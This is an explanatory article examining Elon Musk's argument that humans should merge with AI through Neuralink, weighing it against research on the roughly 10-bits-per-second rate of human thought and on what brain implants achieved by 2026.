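# Elon Musk's claim that humans must merge with AI through Neuralink

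## What Musk said and how the argument runs

Elon Musk's view on brain implants is best known from the headline of a 2018 Axios interview, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has argued since 2016 that artificial intelligence (AI) will eventually far outthink people, and that people will fall behind unless a much faster link connects their brains to it. He describes that link as the long-term purpose of Neuralink, a company he co-founded in 2016.

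A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Neuralink builds one that sits in the skull. A surgeon removes a disc of bone, and a robot sews fine threads into the part of the brain that directs movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story by the journalist Vance, follows Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in January 2024 became the first person to receive the implant. Arbaugh uses it to move a cursor.

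Musk measures the link between person and machine in bits per second, the rate at which a channel carries information. One bit specifies a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits. Picking one of 32 equally likely keys carries five bits, so someone who picks two such keys every second sends ten bits per second. Real typing carries less than the number of keys suggests, because letters are not equally likely. Musk's goal, which he calls "merging" and "symbiosis", goes well beyond using a computer without hands. He means a link so fast that an AI works as part of a person's own mind.

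### The statements from 2016 to 2020

Musk warned about AI before he proposed a remedy. On 3 August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted that he hoped humanity was not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The following year Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and dozens of researchers signed an open letter calling for research into AI's effects on society.

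Musk proposed the remedy on 1 June 2016, in a stage interview at the Code Conference in California. According to *Code Conference (2016)*, a page on the fan-made Musk Wiki, the organisers published a video but no transcript, so the wording here comes from press reports. Musk said that even in a mild future people would be like pets to AI, and that he did not "love the idea of being a house cat". He proposed adding a digital layer on top of the brain's own, which ScienceAlert quoted him as calling "one of the solutions that seems maybe the best". Digital Trends' quotation also includes the "maybe"; Inverse's does not. He was just as tentative about who should build it. BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots* reports him saying that somebody had to, and that if nobody else did, "I should probably do it".

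Three days later he was firmer, tweeting that creating a "neural lace" was "the thing that really matters for humanity to achieve symbiosis with machines". He took the term from the novels of Iain M. Banks, where it means a mesh that grows into the brain and links it to a computer. He suggested that doctors might one day inject such a mesh through the jugular vein.

At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk predicted that "we will probably see a closer merger" of biological and digital intelligence. He said the difficulty was mostly bandwidth, especially on the output side. He also said a fast interface might solve two problems, which The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) quotes as the "control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep control of a system much cleverer than its makers. The usefulness problem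 is what remains for people to do once such a system exists; in Fortune's (2017) summary of the talk, humans would otherwise face becoming useless. Neuralink became publicly known a month later. *Musk diving into minds while reaching for Mars* (2017) quotes Musk's tweet that he could hardly spare the time for it, "but existential risk is too high not to".

Musk was still pressing for regulation in 2017, when he told state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and asked for rules in advance of any disaster, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. By September 2018 he had given up. He told the podcast host Joe Rogan, in a conversation The Singju Post also transcribed, that he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, including President Obama, Congress and the governors, but "this was futile" and he now took "more of a fatalistic attitude".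 He argued that AI would not allow enough time for the usual process, in which regulators act only after people have died. He gave the example of seat belts, which the car industry resisted for more than a decade.

When Rogan then asked whether people would merge with the technology or give way to it, Musk said that merging was "probably the best for us", and added, "If you can't beat it, join it." He had already proposed the neural lace a year before he spoke to the governors, and for a time he pursued both that idea and his campaign. By 2018 the campaign had failed, which is why merging became his main answer.

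In the Axios interview later that year, Musk gave a motive he stressed less elsewhere. He said symbiosis would bring a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on purely digital intelligence.

Neuralink presented its technology in San Francisco in July 2019. Musk said the company would cure important diseases "and ultimately" secure humanity's future "relative to AI", Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* reports. He presented merging as a choice, telling the audience, "This is not a mandatory thing", according to Newser's *Secretive Company Musk Has Sunk $100M Into Opens Up*, which draws on the magazine Motherboard. SiliconANGLE (2019) and KQED both report that he spoke of an "option".

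Musk returned to Rogan's programme in May 2020 and gave one of the fullest statements of the argument. He said the first few versions of the device would only treat brain injuries, and that it might achieve a merger with AI "in the limit over time".

### Neuralink's place in his thinking since 2024

Musk's fullest later statement comes from an August 2024 episode of Lex Fridman's podcast devoted to Neuralink. He said the company's long-term aspiration was "to improve the AI human symbiosis" by raising the bandwidth of communication. Ma (2024), in *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer*, reported the same goal. In 2024 Musk added an explicit link to alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. He said that "we could better align collective human will with AI" if people's output rate rose dramatically, according to the passage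 reproduced in Musk Wiki's *Lex Fridman #438 (2024)*. Asked what use a superintelligence would have for humans, he suggested that they might serve as "a source of will".

Yet in the same interview he said the most important thing for AI was "adherence to truth". Whichever AI won, he said, it should seek the truth as far as possible and nobody should force it to lie. He tied that aim to xAI, the AI company he had founded by then, and its chatbot Grok, so Neuralink was no longer alone in the role it had played in his argument in 2018.

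His statements since then point further in that direction. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind (Fortune, 2025). Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026) relays The Information's account of an August 2026 meeting with the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had bought. Musk reportedly told them that AI would inevitably grow beyond human control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. In October he returned to the boot-loader image he had used as a warning in 2014. This time, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026), he allowed that humanity might count it a success to have started a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth, though he still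 voiced concern about safety.

Musk has not dropped his larger ambition for Neuralink. The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026), drawing on social media, reports that in June 2026 he promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities" as well as restored speech, sight and walking. Vance's story for LIFE also says he expects humans and machines to become one. But he no longer seems to see merging as the main remedy for the danger of AI. In August 2026 he still held his 2018 premise that nobody will control AI, but he drew a different conclusion from it. Landymore objects that if loss of control is inevitable, it hardly matters who builds the system first. Merging at least offered an answer to that objection, because people who had merged with the AI would be part of whatever it became.

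### "Must" or "optional"

Musk's 2020 conversation with Rogan gives the plainest evidence of how strong he means the claim to be. Rev's *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020* (2020) records two exchanges on the subject. When Rogan called symbiosis a scary word, Musk replied, "It's optional." About twenty minutes later, Rogan suggested that symbiosis with AI was almost a requirement for survival. "It's not a requirement", Musk answered. He said people would need "some kind of symbiosis" only if they wanted to be "along for the ride".

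The word "must" comes from journalists. Musk does not say that people must merge with AI in any of the remarks that reporters quoted, or in either of his exchanges with Rogan about merging. Axios used "must" in its headline and in its own summary of the interview, but the words it quotes from Musk are "long-term aspiration". ITPro's article on his 2017 Dubai talk, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive*, uses "must" in the headline and the opening sentence, but then quotes Musk as saying that a closer merger will "probably" come.

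Still, the headlines exaggerated a view Musk had expressed. He tweeted that a neural lace was the thing that "really matters", and told Rogan in 2018 that "we need to" widen the connection between people and their devices. At the 2019 launch, moments after calling the implant a choice, he said it would be "really important at a civilization-level scale". In his view, each person may decline the implant, but merging is the best course available for humanity as a whole. In 2018 he tied the good outcome to wide adoption. If "billions of people" took the implant, he said, the future would reflect "the sum of human will".

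In these interviews, Musk does not address the possibility that most people will not want the implant, even if they can afford it. Each person could refuse it, but the safeguard works only if billions adopt it. The closest he comes is discussing cost, which he thinks would keep few people out because the implant would raise their productivity so much (he guessed tenfold) that they could borrow to pay for it.

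### The argument in six steps

Musk has never published the argument in order. Put together from the interviews, mainly those of 2018 and 2020, it runs as follows.

1. **AI will far exceed people, and nobody can stop or control it.** Musk told Axios it was "obvious" that digital intelligence would pass the biological kind by a substantial margin. To Rogan he said: "we will not control it."
2. **Even a benign AI leaves people behind.** They would be too slow-witted to take part in what it does. If things went worse, he told Axios, people might end up like gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small corners of a world that a cleverer primate has taken over.
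3. **People are already part machine.** A phone remembers and calculates what a brain cannot, and anyone who leaves it at home feels the lack as if a limb were missing.
4. **The slow data rate is what limits this union.** Information passes between a person and a phone through "a tiny straw", and output is the worst of it, since most people now type with their thumbs. (His estimates of human output have ranged from under one bit per second to a hundred.) Speech is no way out, because a speaker has to compress a complex idea into words and loses much of it.
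5. **A fast implant removes the limit.** "Solve the data rate problem", he said in 2018, and the symbiosis of human and machine can last.
6. **AI then remains an extension of human will.** With enough bandwidth the AI does not split off from the person. It serves as a third layer of the mind, alongside the two that Musk sees in the brain already.

Someone can accept the first two steps without wanting Neuralink. Many people who fear AI accept both and conclude that governments should slow it down. The third step makes an implant seem natural by treating a phone as part of the person. An implant is then just a better connection to something people already have, and the only remaining question is how fast that connection is.

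An implant that let people think and act at something like machine speed would deal with the usefulness problem Musk named in Dubai (step 2). It would not by itself deal with the control problem he also named there, because a person could become much more capable through an AI whose aims were not theirs. Musk's remark to Rogan that "It's not a requirement" makes good sense if it is about usefulness, since those who do not mind being left behind can stay as they are. It fits less well with what he had said only a minute or so earlier, that the thing to worry about was an AI "vastly beyond us and decoupled from human will", because staying out of the merger would not protect anyone from such an AI.

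Steps 1 and 6 are also in tension. If nobody can control AI, it is unclear how the future could express the will of billions of people. Musk's answer is that the merged person would not be controlling the AI from outside, because it would be part of them, as the cortex is. The whole safety case therefore depends on how firmly the AI would be bound to the person.

Musk's argument also assumes, though he doesn't say so, that the implant will work and reach a great many people before AI gets too far ahead for humans to catch up. In 2018 he dismissed regulation on the grounds that society could not wait ten years for it once AI had become dangerous. The same year, he told Axios that symbiosis was "probably on the order of a decade" away. The two remarks are consistent if AI was still far from dangerous, because Neuralink had already started work, while regulators would start only after the danger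 appeared. If the danger was close, the implant was open to Musk's own objection to regulation, that it would take too long.

Neuralink's engineers can affect only step 5, and whether their success would matter depends on step 4. If something other than the data rate limits what people can do with their machines, a faster implant would leave people about as far behind AI as before.

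## Whether a faster link would speed up human thought

In May 2020, Musk gave Rogan figures for the slow data rate, the fourth step of his argument. He said someone typing with their thumbs puts out perhaps a hundred bits per second, and "that's being generous". He called gigabits "trivial" for a computer, according to Rev's transcript. A gigabit is a billion bits, so on these figures a computer with a one-gigabit link sends information ten million times as fast as its owner. Musk said that at some point dealing with a person becomes "like talking to a tree" for the machine.

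He also expected an implant to solve his other complaint, that words lose much of a complex idea. With a good enough implant, he told Rogan, "You wouldn't need to talk." Both complaints rest on the assumption that the brain produces finished thoughts faster than people can type or say them. If the brain itself produces thoughts slowly, a faster link would have little to transmit.

### How slow people are

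Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, have challenged that assumption. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they converted nearly a century of published measurements of human performance into bits per second and concluded that people act, perceive and remember at a rate of about 10. The journal *Neuron* published the paper in January 2025.

Their measure is a behavioural information rate: how many bits per second a person's choices carry in a given task. It starts from entropy, which expresses how uncertain an observer is about what someone will do in the next second, and subtracts the part that is only noise:

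I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the possible actions. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer knows the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. The task determines which differences between actions count. In typing, for example, it matters which key the person presses, but not whether they press it a millisecond later. If the person makes no errors, the context predicts every action, so H(A|C) is zero and the rate is the entropy of the correct actions.

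For typing, Zheng and Meister took an expert who manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters to a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. At five bits a keystroke, the figure for 32 equally likely keys, the total would be 50 bits per second. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit. The sum is therefore:

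2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops steeply when they copy random letters. Most people also type much more slowly than the expert. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about four bits per second by the same calculation.

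Zheng and Meister made similar calculations for many other activities:

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits studied in five minutes | 5 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | Choice among up to ten lamps, divided by reaction time | 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between small targets | Best performance over short bursts | 10–12 |
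| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to a talk in English | 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising an object | Half a second per picture | 30–50 |

Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* puts Zheng and Meister's results at about five to 20 bits per second. The last three rows are above that range, so "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister say many of their estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

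The figure for speech looks like the largest exception, since talking is how people usually share ideas. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds but only about 13 when measured by its words. A listener who knows the language can predict many of the sounds from the words, just as a reader can predict letters. Zheng and Meister also get 13, by multiplying a comfortable lecturing pace of 160 words a minute by the same one bit per character.

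Even 39 is well below Musk's hundred, so Zheng and Meister rate human output as slower than Musk does. Like him, they expect machines to outpace people, and they compare humans who stray into tasks built for faster machines to snails on a highway. But they disagree with him about why human output is slow.

### Whether the hands are to blame

If slow fingers were the main obstacle, people should process information much faster in tasks that hardly use them. Blindfolded Rubik's Cube solving tests this, because the solver studies the cube before turning it. A standard cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which means he took in roughly 12 bits per second. Solvers tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning, whereas turning would take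 nearly all of it if the hands were much slower than the mind.

Zheng and Meister checked whether having to remember what he saw slows the solver down. They looked at a memory sport in which contestants study a shuffled pack of cards and recall its order only after a five-minute wait. The rate stayed within a factor of two of 10 bits per second, although the contestants had to hold the cards in memory far longer than the solver does. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck".

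The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. One cone cell, a light-sensitive cell used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million of them, so together they could carry 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister use a round figure of a billion bits per second for what enters the senses and divide it by the 10 bits per second that a person acts on, which gives a ratio of a hundred million. They do not know why the ratio is so large.

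Zheng and Meister explain why people feel that they think faster than they do, calling the effect "the Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could turn to any one of about a thousand (2¹⁰) thoughts or actions in the next second. Because each is available, they all seem present at once, but they come one at a time. Vision produces a similar impression. The whole scene seems sharp because the eye can turn to any part of it, yet a reader cannot make out letters a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he "could just use a telephone".

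That forecast is based on behaviour, and nobody has yet tested it with an implant. The cube and card results are evidence against the idea that hands are the problem, but they measure how fast people absorb and retain material set by someone else, not how fast their own ideas arise. Zheng and Meister illustrate that second speed mainly with a rough estimate from the game Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of something within a few seconds and the guesser identifies it with 20 yes-or-no questions. Twenty such answers distinguish about a million possibilities, so the player picked at 10 bits per second or less.

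It is also uncertain how fixed the limit is. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) pointed out that earlier claims of a constant rate were based on simple choices between separate options. They studied tasks that linked vision to continuous movement, and separated the predictable part of people's responses from the part that corrected errors. The error-correcting part carried more information as the task became harder, so people can evidently raise their rate when a task demands it. This doesn't show how high the rate can go, and a modest rise would do little to support Musk's argument, because his comparison involves a factor of millions.

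### Three meanings of "bandwidth"

An implant maker can truthfully advertise a thousandfold increase in bandwidth that gives its users almost no extra speed. The word covers several quantities, which Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, sorts into three levels:

- **Interface bandwidth** is the amount of raw brain signal a device can record or stimulate. It grows with the number of electrodes and the detail each one captures.
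- **Decodable brain states** are the patterns that software can tell apart in those recordings, such as an intended movement to the left or a word the person is about to say.
- **Confirmed expression** is what the person selects, recognises and accepts as their own message or action.

Engineers can record more neural data by adding hardware. Better recordings let them decode a person's intentions more accurately, because the signals for any one intention are noisy and spread over many neurons. But a recording can never contain more information about a person's choices than the choices themselves do. If someone makes 10 bits' worth of choices each second, a small implant might recover six of those bits and a much larger one nearly all 10. A further thousandfold increase in electrodes would make the decoding more reliable but could not raise the rate above 10 bits per second.

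Matt Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read a number plate but can then send the billing office only the plate's few characters. Angle heads Paradromics, a company that makes high-data-rate brain implants, and published the essay on its website, so he has a commercial interest in such devices. He nevertheless accepts that if behaviour runs below 100 bits per second, a 1959 telephone modem could transmit everything a person wants to do.

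The last level is slow partly because people have many thoughts they don't mean to say. An implant that decodes speech may pick up a word the person is reading silently, or one they considered and rejected. A device that can read more will pick up more of these candidates, and somebody has to choose among them. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) tried to measure the capacity of the mental processes that select and prioritise information. They varied how uncertain their stimuli were and how long people saw them, and estimated the capacity at three to four bits per second. If confirming a decoded thought uses the same processes, it will remain slow however good the implant becomes.

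Software that predicts the rest of a sentence saves the user many separate selections, which Jiang counts as a real gain. But text that the software could predict adds little information about what the user wanted. If an AI expands a short instruction into ten pages, the user has still chosen only the instruction.

Jiang therefore expects the benefits of more bandwidth to level off. Early gains can be large, especially for someone whose injury has cut the path from brain to muscle, but later gains depend on how quickly the person forms intentions, which the electrodes don't speed up.

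Musk's comparison mixes these levels by setting the raw data a computer can move, in gigabits per second, against a person's deliberate output of a hundred bits per second. A video call uses millions of bits per second to carry a conversation worth a few tens of bits per second. For a fairer comparison, suppose an AI writes a thousand characters of English a second. By the measure used for the typist, it puts out about 1,000 bits per second, a hundred times the human rate. That gap is wide, and running many copies of the AI would widen it, but it is far smaller than the ten-millionfold gap between Musk's figures.

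Musk's complaint about words is better founded. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a word as an index into a table that speaker and listener share, though the entries in their tables differ. They cite research that found between five and 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. So language does lose something, as Musk says, but a wider channel would not automatically restore it, because a brain pattern that means "penguin" to one person would still need translating for another.

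### Sending information into the brain

Musk considers output the bigger problem, but he also wants faster input. He told Rogan that someone who wanted to speak another language could "just download the program".

The brain already receives far more sensory information than it can use. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, but people read at fewer than 50. A fast reader can skim at roughly three times an ordinary pace, but understands less. Even Angle, whose company sells bandwidth, concedes that more sensory input "is unlikely to raise our cognitive throughput".

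Downloading knowledge would instead require changing the brain directly. Jiang argues that this cannot work for physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size of the hands, the strength of the fingers, the sound of the instrument and years of correcting mistakes. Copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would leave out most of that, though stimulation might help the second person learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether anyone could write facts or abstract concepts into a brain. Learning a language involves both kinds of learning, since pronunciation is a physical skill and vocabulary is not. Of Musk's claims about input, the 10-bit limit does least to refute the one about downloading. But downloading would require knowing how a particular brain stores what it knows, which a faster connection would not reveal.

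Faster exchange with the world also does not necessarily make a mind more capable. *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, a Substack post by mdserruya, notes that bonobos have much the same eyes, ears and hands as people. The brain's internal organisation sets humans apart, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". The comparison leaves out part of Musk's proposal, which is to connect people to an AI that would do some of the thinking for them. A bonobo with a useful AI attached might well achieve more, but the added ability would come from the AI, which a person can already reach through a keyboard.

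### Movement and experience

The best-known scientific objection to the 10-bit figure is that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement. In a published comment summarised by Xie and Alanwar, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to this kind of control, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Someone who trips and recovers, for example, makes many rapid adjustments without choosing any of them. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including unconscious control would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

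The objection is a good one against a claim about the whole nervous system, but it does not support this step in Musk's argument. He wants to convey ideas and intentions to an AI, and the signals that keep a person upright contain very little of either. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei called the case for a low rate "pretty airtight".

Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if each of 14 major joints can take ten positions and the description updates ten times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). He then imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog, so each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could send that bit to a robot and score just as well, but would miss the aiming, the throwing and most of the fun.

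Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed people could direct a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, and that software could describe a scene aloud to someone who is blind. Angle replies that such tools are welcome as interim help, but that no sighted person would permanently trade vision for spoken descriptions. He also says people want to move their own bodies rather than have an AI do it for them.

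Despite his commercial interest, this is a sound argument for building high-bandwidth implants for people who have lost movement or sight, and perhaps eventually for others who want to feel a robot's body as their own, but it gives no reason to think the same implants would let anyone keep pace with an AI. Angle himself writes that the low figures "upend" the stories in which implants let people transcend their limits.

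### The possibility of a faster inner stream

Musk's step would hold if the brain were found to produce meaningful thoughts much faster than people can express them, because an implant could then tap those thoughts directly. Jiang accepts that existing studies cannot rule this out, because they measured people using ordinary bodies and familiar tasks. How fast the brain might produce such thoughts "remains an empirical question".

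Zheng and Meister do not entirely rule out a hidden stream of finished ideas. The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons, and they cannot explain why it needs so many to handle 10 bits per second. They also suspect that experiments have made the region look simpler than it is, because researchers usually give subjects very simple choices. They guess that the extra neurons help people switch rapidly between small tasks, which would not amount to such a stream.

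Other evidence makes a very fast stream unlikely. People who face two tasks at once delay the second until they have dealt with the first, even when the tasks use different senses or limbs. Chess grandmasters examine lines of play one after another, though they would gain a great deal from examining several at once. Jiang adds an argument from evolution. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms have kept similar frequencies, possibly because muscles still work at much the same speed. A brain that evolved to control a body had little use for intentions that ran hundreds of times faster than the body could act.

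An implant could show that a faster link speeds up human thought if its users, after practice, deliberately expressed themselves several times faster than people can speak. The 2023 speech implant that Zheng and Meister cite was too slow to show this, at 62 words a minute, half the speed of the typist they describe.

The stream would also have to be very fast to do what Musk wants. A stream of 1,000 bits per second, a hundred times the rate that Zheng and Meister found, would let its owner match the AI imagined earlier, which writes a thousand characters a second. The owner would fall behind once someone ran a second copy or a faster model. The gigabit link in Musk's own comparison would still be a million times faster than the stream, the same ratio he mentioned to Rogan just before he brought up the tree.

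## What brain implants can do in 2026, and how far that is from merging

More than 30 people had received a Neuralink implant by November 2026. It lets people who cannot use their hands move a cursor and type, though more slowly than most people type by hand. So far it only reads signals from the brain. Merging in Musk's sense would require an implant that is much faster than hands and can send signals into the brain.

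### From nerve cell to cursor

The implant, called the N1, is about the size of a coin. Its 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, reach a few millimetres into the motor cortex. Each thread has 16 electrodes, which makes 1,024 in all. When a neuron near an electrode fires, the voltage there changes for about a thousandth of a second. The implant measures the voltage at every electrode 20,000 times a second and stores each measurement as a ten-bit number:

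1,024 electrodes × 20,000 measurements per second × 10 bits ≈ 200 million bits per second

The implant's radio can send only about one million bits per second. In a public challenge, Neuralink asked programmers to compress the data from the implant's electrodes more than 200-fold, in under a millisecond and on less than 10 milliwatts, including the radio's use.

The power limit comes from heat. *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that an implant must not warm the surrounding brain by more than about 1 °C. That limits the whole device to about 70 milliwatts, or 35 with a safety margin, of which the radio can use about 10. The N1's Bluetooth radio needs roughly ten billionths of a joule per bit, so 10 milliwatts is enough to send about a million bits per second.

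Neuralink wanted the compression to be lossless, so that a computer could rebuild every measurement exactly. Sen and colleagues report that lossless methods can shrink such recordings less than tenfold, because much of the signal is random electrical noise. Implants therefore have to discard most of what they record. A common method is to send only the times when the voltage crosses a threshold, a sign that a neuron has fired. This loses the weaker fluctuations between pulses and the shape of each pulse, which helps to identify the type of cell.

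A phone or computer outside the head decodes the signals. The user imagines different movements while software learns which firing patterns go with each one, and the software can then turn new patterns into cursor movements. With practice, people stop noticing how they do it, and in that limited sense a cursor can already feel like part of the person. Leigh Hochberg, a neuroscientist who has run several implant trials, told Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip* that he takes it as a good sign when participants can't explain how they just did something.

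Sen and colleagues list several faster laboratory radios that send over a billion bits per second through animal tissue, using a few trillionths of a joule per bit. That would be enough for an implant with 10,000 electrodes, but one with a million would need a radio about ten times as fast and even more efficient. The radio does not limit today's users, though. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, the N1 can transmit about 100,000 times as many bits per second as Arbaugh achieves with his cursor.

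### Arbaugh's cursor score

Neuralink measures cursor control with a game called Webgrid. One square in a grid lights up, and the player has to move the cursor there and click. The score uses a formula that Krishna Shenoy's team at Stanford University devised for comparing implants:

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(S_c − S_i, 0) / t

B is the score in bits per second, N the number of squares, S_c and S_i the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t the time in seconds. The formula subtracts one from N because it was written for on-screen keyboards, where one key is used only for deleting. Each incorrect selection cancels a correct one, and the "max" keeps the score from falling below zero.

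On a 30 by 30 grid, each correct click counts for log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. A player who makes 57 correct clicks and three wrong ones in a minute has a net total of 54, which works out to 8.8 bits per second.

Neuralink (2024) reported that Arbaugh scored 4.6 in his first research session and had reached 8.0 by May 2024. Both scores are higher than the rates of 1.4 to 3.7 that three volunteers achieved in a 2017 Stanford study, which Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites for comparison.

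In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, however, many of the threads pulled out of his brain. About 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. Arbaugh asked whether surgeons could remove, fix or replace the device, but the medical team preferred not to operate again. His score dropped until Neuralink changed the decoding software. On the 133rd day after surgery, with about 15 per cent of his electrodes active, he reached 9.51 bits per second, roughly one correct square a second on a 30-by-30 grid. The second recipient kept about 400 working electrodes.

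Arbaugh's recovery shows how much practice and better software can improve performance with the same signals, or even with fewer. It also fits a finding by Shenoy's team that each additional electrode improves performance by less than the one before. Bliss Chapman, a former Neuralink engineer, set the company's best score, 17.1 on a slightly larger grid, with an ordinary mouse.

The Webgrid score also overstates how fast someone can communicate, because the squares light up at random, while letters in a message are partly predictable. According to ElonX, typing with a cursor and an on-screen keyboard reaches no more than about 40 correct characters a minute. At the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister used for typing, that is less than one bit per second.

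### Typing and speaking

Implants produce text faster when they decode finger movements or speech directly. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's users have typed 40 words a minute by imagining their fingers moving on a keyboard, and that the company's VOICE trial aims for 140 words a minute by decoding speech.

The best evidence that brain implants can produce speech outside the laboratory comes from BrainGate, an academic project. One participant, Casey Harrell, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) describes how, when he tries to speak, software turns the activity of his brain's speech areas into words and plays them in a version of his own voice. Live in the Future's *421 Electrodes Just Outperformed 1,024* gives his speed as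 56 words a minute, with 99 per cent of words correct. He used the system at home for 3,800 hours over two years, produced nearly two million words and kept a full-time job. He has 256 electrodes, a quarter as many as Neuralink's implant, and they connect to the computer by wires through his skull.

The table gives these speeds in bits, using the same measure as for the expert typist earlier (five characters per word, one bit per character).

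| Way of producing words | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined typing with a Neuralink implant | 40 | 3 |
| Ordinary typing, average of the Finnish volunteers | 51 | 4 |
| Harrell's speech implant, at home | 56 | 5 |
| The 2023 speech implant cited by Zheng and Meister | 62 | 5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for VOICE | 140 | 12 |
| A comfortable lecture | 160 | 13 |

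Even Neuralink's target speed for speech is slightly below that of a lecture. Reaching it would transform the lives of people who cannot talk, but they would communicate no faster than other people.

Paradromics, which Matt Angle heads, first implanted its Connexus device in a person for long-term use in June 2026. The recipient is a woman in her 60s whose motor neuron disease has badly affected her speech. In September, Paradromics announced that she could choose her own words and had used the device to talk to her grandchildren by telephone. The first sentence she chose was, "Okay, I have a lot to say." The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech. It did not say how fast she speaks through the device.

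Paradromics advertises a speed of more than 200 bits per second for its implant in *Think Fast*, which would be over 20 times Neuralink's early results. But the company measured that speed in sheep, on a benchmark it designed itself, so the figure cannot show how fast a person could express anything through the device.

### Who the trials are for

Neuralink's trials have enrolled people with severe paralysis, including seven in Britain, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The investigator there, the neurosurgeon William Muirhead, says such implants might relieve paralysis, loss of speech and blindness. Paradromics limits its trial to people with severe motor impairment.

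None of these trials tests enhancement in healthy people. Contrary Research says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe. At present, a healthy volunteer would take on the risks of brain surgery for a slower connection, since people score higher on Webgrid with a computer mouse than with the implant, and the average typist types faster than implant users do.

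Even the medical uses are still experimental. In November 2026 Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, called LINK. A company needs this kind of study before it can ask to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. As Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, approval of the trial is not approval of the implant, and Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or when it expects to finish.

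### Writing to the brain

An implant writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around it fire. Doctors already use this to treat Parkinson's disease, a treatment Musk compared on Rogan's programme to kicking a faulty television. Stimulating the brain's touch area can produce sensations of touch, and Jiang cites an experiment in which this feedback helped a person control a robotic arm.

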